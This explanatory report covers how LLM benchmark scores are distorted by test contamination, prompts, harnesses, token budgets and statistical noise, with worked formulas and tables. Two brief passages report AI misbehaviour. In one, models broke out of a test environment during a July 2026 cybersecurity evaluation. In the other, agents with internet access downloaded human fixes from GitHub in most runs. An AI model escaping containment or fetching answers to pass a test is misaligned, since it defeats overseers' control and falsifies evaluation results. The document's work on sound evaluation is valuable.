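Another way to check whether a model has trained on the test questions is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether it scores lower on them. This doesn't require access to the training data, but it works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

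Yi-6B-Chat's score fell the most, from 43.7% to 35.7%. The leading models' scores barely changed, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the answers. As evidence, they point to Mistral's largest model, the only one in its family that did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Weak models had not merely memorized answers either, since Phi-2 lost six points but still solved half of the new problems.

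Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, which made 5,000 questions. They tested 25 models. Five that also took GSM1k show how far the two tests agree:

| Model | Points lost on GSM1k | Points lost on GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 4.4 | 6.5 |
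| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | −0.6 (a gain) |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Neither test showed evidence of contamination in GPT-4o, but their results for Llama conflict. The prompt may be part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues used a different prompt, Llama's drop in score on GSM1k shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation of the drops, but also hypothesized that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They also tested questions with an irrelevant remark added, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. GPT-4o scored 94.9% without such remarks and 63.1% with them. This weakness is striking, but it has more to do with distraction than with leaked questions.

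The main result has not held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their drops are not statistically significant under a test that treats the original 100 questions as a sample too. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the old ones, and when they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. Those four models may have been worse at arithmetic with large numbers. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, memorized patterns were the only explanation they could find.

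All 20 models are small and now old, and even in 2024 the leading models showed little or no gap on GSM1k, so memorized answers are a poor explanation for today's high scores on school arithmetic. For newer models, the best evidence comes from programming.

### Exposed and fresh tasks: a worked example

A common way to estimate inflation is to compare a model's score on tasks it may have seen, E, with its score on tasks that appeared after its training ended, F. The trouble is that the gap has two parts:

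E − F = c + d

Here c is what exposure added to the score, and d is what the model lost because the fresh tasks were harder. In data from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 tasks that were newer than the model. Someone who ignored d would wrongly conclude that exposure had added all 29.5 points of the difference.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the code. They reworded each bug report, renamed the project's files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote the code around the fault without changing what it did. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still had the original bug and otherwise worked. If a model depends on having seen the original code, the disguise should make it do worse on old tasks but not on new ones.

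| GPT-5.4-mini | Original code | Disguised code | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

Subtracting the loss on new tasks from the loss on old ones gives an estimate of 11.2 points for c. The other 18.3 points of the gap would then come mostly from a difference in difficulty, along with any effect of memorization that the disguise did not remove.

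Even the 11.2-point estimate is uncertain, because the model solved only 19 of the new tasks. If the disguise itself had made tasks harder, and had reduced passes by the same proportion as on the old tasks, the model would have lost four or five of the 19, which is a small number to base a conclusion on. Some of the 11.2 points also reflect legitimate knowledge. Rewording the bug reports alone did not lower GPT-5.4-mini's score, while renaming alone lowered it by 6.4 points. A human expert on Django would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it. The estimate is better read as the advantage of familiar code than as the share of answers the model had memorized.

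The other models' scores fell by between 6.0 points (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) and 14.4 points (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite took only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Most of these models are cheaper ones, and stronger models may depend on familiar code to a different degree.

Even within a single benchmark, differences in difficulty can look like the effects of contamination. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which models did far better on the HumanEval and MBPP questions that most resembled their training data. But people post easy questions most often. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so models would do better on duplicated problems even if the duplicates didn't help them.

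A controlled experiment avoids this. Singh created 2,048 tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out, and trained two copies of each model on opposite halves of those facts. Every task then had a score from a copy that had seen its answer and from one that had not:

effect = average over tasks of (score if exposed − score if not exposed)

Without exposure, the models chose correctly about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. This shows that exposure can raise scores, but the size of the gain depends on the model, the kind of task and the training, so the results don't justify subtracting a standard amount from scores on other benchmarks.

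Public tasks don't always show the effect either. *DDBench* (2026) tests models on old public bugs in distributed systems, which run across many computers. If models relied heavily on memory, they should do better on older bugs and more popular projects, because these have had more time or more places to appear online. The correlations with success were close to zero (−0.11 for the date of the fix and +0.01 for popularity). SWE Atlas compared successful solutions with the human ones and found no sign of verbatim copying. Neither check rules out subtler help from memory, but together with the results on SWE-bench Verified, they suggest judging each benchmark separately.

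### Keeping tests clean

The easiest defence is a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files and remove them before training. OpenAI recommends using these strings along with password protection. Canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and they fail when somebody copies a question without the string or rewords it.

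Time-stamped benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench keep adding new questions, so testers can score a model using only those that appeared after its training data ended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this prevents exposure but does not detect it, and that someone must keep adding questions. The set of new questions is often small, its difficulty can change from month to month, and each new model's later training cutoff rules out some of them. New questions may also follow familiar patterns. Using recent questions also doesn't stop a model from searching for the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues conclude that testers must check the records of each run for such searches, since a benchmark's makers cannot rule them out in advance. Cutting off internet access helps, but in July 2026 models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation.

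A private test set is the best protection against direct copying, but it does less against other routes into the training data. In Angulo and colleagues' example, a secret medical test built from published case reports is contaminated from the start, because the reports are already in the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer, so Zhang and colleagues withheld some GSM1k problems even from the models they tested.

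Outsiders cannot inspect a secret test. Engineers found SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks because they could read and run them. If the test had been secret, it could have kept producing scores without anyone outside noticing the faults. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by publishing 50 sample problems and their checks on difficulty, and by promising to release the full set by June 2025. Companies often disclose much less about their internal benchmarks. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reports 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that the post gives no results on this test for other companies' models and no information about what the tasks are or how anyone checked them.

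## Prompts, tools and computing budgets

On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the harness that Scale AI uses for every model and 55.4% in Claude Code, its own developer's harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite these results to warn against attributing a score to the model alone. The score also depends on the prompt, harness, tools, number of attempts and *inference budget*, the amount of computation the model may use on a task. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance by adjusting these conditions.

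### More than one attempt

The simplest way to raise a score is to let the model try again. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so its pass@5 is 83%. Its pass@10 is 97%.

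Scores on whole benchmarks rarely rise that much, because a model's chance of success differs from task to task. Suppose a model scores 30% because it has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Five attempts raise its score to 49%, and no number of attempts can take it past 50%. Testers therefore estimate pass@k task by task. They make *n* attempts at each task, count the successes *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains a success:

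pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Pass@k is a fair measure when somebody can recognize a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, and a proof checker rejects faulty proofs. But a company that receives five patches for a bug doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests and has to find the good patch itself.

*Majority voting* needs no such check. The harness collects several answers and submits the most common one. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three of five answers will be right 84% of the time. If it has a 30% chance, that falls to 16%, so voting can lower accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong, unless its wrong answers differ from one another. Voting also does little for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Ku (2026) tried five-way voting with eight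 reasoning models on the American law school admission test in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* and found no meaningful gain.

### How much the wording matters

Early language models were sensitive to the layout of a prompt. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small formatting changes could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. That was an extreme case, and the median spread for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points. As late as 2025, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reported shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt.

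Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the questions in ways that left the correct answer unchanged, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each type. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas or remarks | Paraphrases |
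|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Published benchmarks contain few typos, so the last three columns are a better guide to how much two careful testers might differ. Each figure also describes the worst change of its type, and because the team ran each version only once, some of the loss may be chance. Still, a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.)

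Ku found much less sensitivity. The study compared a prompt that contained just the question, one with instructions to act as an expert tutor and follow a set method, and one with an instruction to reply with a single letter. Across 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to vary, but the weaker QwQ-32B also stayed within a tenth of a point of 93.2%. All these models worked through each question before answering, which may have made the wording matter less. Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because when Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three damaging word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

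The wrong prompt still occasionally ruins a result. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, one of the best models at the time, a yes-or-no task from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half of the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt and no examples, it got 143 of 154 questions right. A tester who had tried only the standard prompt might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

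Some apparent failures occur because the grading program cannot extract the model's answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared 140,000 outputs from four models under different prompt formats and found that accuracy depended strongly on whether the program could extract an answer. Reading a sample of the outputs would expose this problem.

### Harnesses and tools

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when comparable models attempt long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. In Scale AI's harness, the six leading models on SWE-Bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of one another, which is about half of what Claude Opus 4.5 gained by moving to Claude Code. They say they would be proved wrong if an experiment that tried several models in several harnesses found more variation between models than between harnesses.

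Dan and colleagues have since run one, with three open-weight models, three harnesses and all 642 tasks of their corrected SWE-Bench Pro. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the harness 0.3% and the choice of task 32%. For programming in well-made harnesses, this is good evidence against the thesis. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

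Most comparisons of harnesses also don't account for random variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically reversed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three harnesses.

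There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in a harness called OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. But on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. One model's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting which harness will work best for another model.

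A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model, either. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 tasks on the software that runs AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, but 73.6% and 69.8% respectively in their developers' harnesses. These gaps are only one and three tasks, so chance may explain them. Chance can have a larger effect on smaller samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness settings moved GPT-4o's score on 15 simulated customer service tasks by 27 points, or four tasks. The noise in a single run was about half that.

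The largest reported effects often involve a harness poorly suited to the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when testers moved it from a programming harness to a general-purpose one. Competent harnesses tend to give similar scores, but a bad one can halve them, so a surprisingly low score is a reason to inspect the harness before attributing the score to the model.

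Tools can change what a test measures. When Liu and Han first gave models internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen downloaded the human fix from GitHub in 71% of their runs. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the connection.

### How much computing is enough

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters. The study comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. It covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, along with AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests.

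The team gave every model the same harness and a very large budget. When a model's working memory filled up, the harness replaced earlier steps with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a separate check ended the run if the model kept repeating itself. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of these runs, the harness showed the model whether each answer was right (or, for the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the top of each benchmark's usual range to the largest in the study.

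| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
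| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so a difference of 11.7 points is fewer than two problems.

The small gains in programming depend on which budget is treated as usual. Terminal-Bench's time limits range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the 3.3-hour limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in July 2026, instead starts from one million tokens and reports that raising the budget to ten million improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. Many published tests may therefore have used budgets too small to show what the models could do, although the most generous tests did not.

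The scoring favours large budgets as well. A task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later submitted a wrong one, so part of the gain comes from having more attempts, as in pass@k. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. Without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception because models that reached a correct patch tended to keep it.

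Testers can also split the same budget among several shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs solved 60.6% of the questions at least once, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On FrontierMath the figures were 65.3% and 62.5%, and three of the newest models did better with the single long run. A mathematical problem may take many steps, and a short run can end before the model solves it.

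### Why a fixed limit hides more of a newer model

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. In one of its cybersecurity tests, The Last Ones, a model has to break into a simulated company network and steal data, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A lower limit can make a newer model fail a task like this that it would otherwise complete, but it doesn't change the result for an older model that would fail anyway.

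AISI's other cybersecurity test, a set of 71 shorter hacking challenges, shows the effect most clearly. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and the newer ones generally gained more from each increase in budget. AISI also calculated time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% chance of success. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14. Over the previous year of releases, progress looked about 60% faster at the larger budget.

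The pattern is weaker on other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving, but on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, newer models gained little or no more from extra tokens than older ones did. The study tested only six models with one harness, so it can't show exactly where the effect stops. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

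Higher spending on newer models does not prove that they are less efficient, because they may be doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from the case where computing costs more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second case threatens to make the work too expensive to be worth doing.

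Larger token budgets are affordable for a single run, but the returns diminish. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens. Runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. To find a sensible limit, AISI's partner Irregular, a security company, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure falls when a larger budget lets the model start to succeed, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that still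 fail.

Readers often can't tell what token limit applied. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, including launch posts and leaderboards, and 42 did not report one.

### Two uneven comparisons

Developers know their own models well and have an incentive to find the settings that make those models perform best. They may test rivals' models with default settings or copy their scores from old reports. The resulting table can mislead readers about which model is better, even if every score in it is accurate.

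In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and set this beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 had seen five example questions and given one answer. Gemini had produced 32 worked answers to each question, and the harness took the majority answer if enough of them agreed, or otherwise a single answer produced without sampling. Google labelled the methods and published the missing scores in its technical report:

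| Model | Five examples, one answer | 32 worked answers with selective voting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led Gemini by 2.7 points with one method and trailed it by 2.7 with the other. The voting rule also suited Gemini. According to the same report, ordinary majority voting over 32 answers would have raised Gemini's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, while GPT-4's whole gain came from ordinary voting. Gemini did score 90.0%, but people who asked each model a question only once had no reason to expect Gemini to do better.

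In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath and said that no other model had reached 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since Epoch AI's test had 290 problems and an earlier version had 180. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had first tested, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had optimized the released version for speed and practical use.

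OpenAI said at the announcement that its December score came from aggressive computing settings, so the lower result does not show that the score was false. The two tests differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of each difference. Computing could plausibly account for a good part of the gap, because McFadyen and colleagues' survey of published settings reports that Epoch AI's harness then allowed only 100,000 tokens per problem. Epoch AI later raised the limit to a million. But customers in April could buy only the released model, and the December score was a poor predictor of that model's performance at ordinary settings.

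### Identical settings or best effort

One fair policy is to test every model with the same prompt, harness and budget. This shows which model does better under those conditions, and outsiders can check the result. However, a shared harness may favour developers who trained their models on a similar one. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when testers moved them to another.

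The other policy is to find the best settings for each model. This shows what each model can do for someone who puts in the effort to tune it, which is closer to what a company choosing between finished products wants to know. It is also the right approach for an absence claim, since a determined attacker won't stop at the default settings. But it is hard to put equal effort into each model. If one team spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on its rival's, the result partly measures the difference in effort. It would be fairer to let each developer choose the settings for its own model under a common spending limit, or to have an independent tester spend the same time on each.

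A comparison claim is strongest when the same model leads under both policies. If the order changes, as it did with Gemini and GPT-4, the claim should name the settings. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. Readers can then compare models at the budget available to them and see whether a score was still rising when the test ended. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would accept either testing all models in one fixed harness or testing every model in every harness, as long as developers disclose what they used.

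Best-effort testing needs its own rules, because someone who tries enough prompts on the same questions will eventually find one that happens to suit those questions. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, is a checklist that tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. It also tells them to guard against leakage between tuning and test data, and to report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. The checklist includes practical ways to improve the model's performance, such as fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help.

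AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. It also describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. No checklist can guarantee that testers have found a model's best performance. AISI is working on a stopping rule for computing budgets, a "minimum informative budget" beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks.

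## Statistical uncertainty in scores and rankings

Even when two models take the same test in the same harness with the same budget, one can score higher by luck. The questions may have suited it, or it may have done better on them than it usually would. Error bars show how far luck could have moved a score, but they cover only the kinds of luck included in the calculation.

### What the error bar covers

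A benchmark score can depend on three kinds of sampling. The questions are a sample of the many similar ones the benchmark's makers could have chosen. The model's answers are also a sample, since it might answer differently on another run. If a person or a model grades the answers, another grader might disagree. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a statistical framework for measuring how reliable model graders are.

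For years, developers published scores without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how to calculate them with methods that are routine in other sciences. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions, in order to estimate how the model would score on that whole population.

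The US standards institute NIST made this distinction part of its guidance in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider population of questions). An error bar for benchmark accuracy needs to cover only variation between runs, but one for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also cover the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Comparison and ability claims usually need generalized accuracy, while a score claim needs only benchmark accuracy.

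A benchmark's published error bars can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench for confidence intervals that cover only variation between runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck in a single run, but they don't show how the models would do on different tasks.

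### The same model on another day

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses and at two settings, ten times each. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

The scores varied even at temperature zero, a setting that in theory makes a model choose the most probable token every time, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. On one Django task, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Temperature zero also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, partly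 because it changes the behaviour being measured.

An average score can be fairly stable even when results on individual tasks are not. In its better harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran another model five times on 32 test cases. Sixteen of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

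Newer models' scores also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests models on building 32 web applications, repeated its evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A gap of 0.001 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is therefore too small to show which is better.

### The standard error of a pass rate

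The usual measure of a score's uncertainty is its *standard error*. For a model that attempts each of *n* tasks once and passes a share *p* of them, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. This interval accounts for both the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, since both affect every result. If the model attempts each task five times, the tester should average the five results for each task and calculate the standard error from the spread of those 500 averages. Treating the 2,500 attempts as separate tasks would make the interval too narrow.

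The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's *clustered* standard error allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. In Miller's data from Anthropic models, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the error barely changed.

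Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so its tasks may be related too, but this seems to have little effect on how much luck inflates the top score on its leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that inflation at 1.12 points, or 1.16 points when they allowed for correlation between tasks from the same project.

### Is 80% better than 78%?

Suppose model A passes 400 of 500 tasks and model B passes 390. Their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.9 points. If all a reader has is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

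SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

which is 2.6 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −3 to +7 points, so B may well be the better model.

The reader can do better with the results on each task. Both models took the same test, so an easy set of tasks would have helped both, and that part of the luck cancels out. The *paired* standard error takes this into account:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B))

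Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. These results have a correlation of 0.7:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 20 | 80 |

The paired standard error is 1.4 points, and the interval runs from −0.8 to +4.8. It still includes zero because, as the table shows, the models disagree on only 50 tasks and A wins 30 of them. If each of those tasks were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five.

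The same reasoning applies to the three-task gap between first and second place on Vals AI's leaderboard. Even if Claude Opus 5 had solved every task DeepSeek V4 Pro solved plus three more, that would be like three coin tosses landing the same way, which happens a quarter of the time.

A correlation of 0.7 is also higher than is typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation near 0.5. At that correlation, the error in the example would be 1.8 points.

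To find out how many tasks would settle the matter, a tester needs *v*, the variance of the difference between the models' results on a single task, and δ, the smallest lead worth detecting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. In the example, *v* is about 0.1, so detecting a true two-point lead takes about 1,950 tasks. With 500 tasks, testers can reliably detect only leads of about four points or more. Because δ is squared, detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting the two-point lead takes about 3,250 tasks, and without pairing it takes about 6,500.

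Repeated runs can make scores more precise without adding questions. Wang found that when two models take the same questions, random variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two typical models need to be about 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Comparing the models question by question reduces that gap to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. More runs cannot remove the noise from the choice of questions, so in one of Miller's examples, averaging can remove at most two-thirds of a score's variance.

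Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per model, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation treats the benchmark's 500 tasks as fixed, so nine runs per model could establish that one model beats another on those tasks, but not that it would do so on 500 new ones.

### Ranking twenty models

Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all twenty are equally good and someone tests every pair at the usual 5% level, nine or ten pairs will appear significantly different on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 92%. A reader who looks for the most striking gap in the table is likely to find one of these false positives.

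The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 190 comparisons, a lead must exceed 3.65 standard errors to count, instead of 1.96. In the example of A and B, that raises the required lead from 2.8 points to 5.2. Holm's correction is a little less strict because it applies that threshold only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others, stopping at the first that fails. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a free program, evalstats, that widens the intervals automatically and marks models that are statistically tied.

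The same tests can give an interval for a model's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe the method:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number significantly worse

If two of twenty models are significantly better than a given model and eleven are significantly worse, that model ranks between third and ninth. When only one model's rank is of interest, the correction for multiple comparisons needs to cover only the comparisons that involve that model. Rank intervals for all the models at once need a correction that covers every comparison, as *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains.

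Another approach is to resample the tasks. Xu and colleagues did this for the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of February 2026. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries again, and did this 5,000 times. Two entries were tied for first on the leaderboard with 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. The 80% rank interval for both leaders ran from first to sixth. They put 13 entries in the top tier because each one's interval included sixth place. With 95% intervals, the tier grew to 24. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

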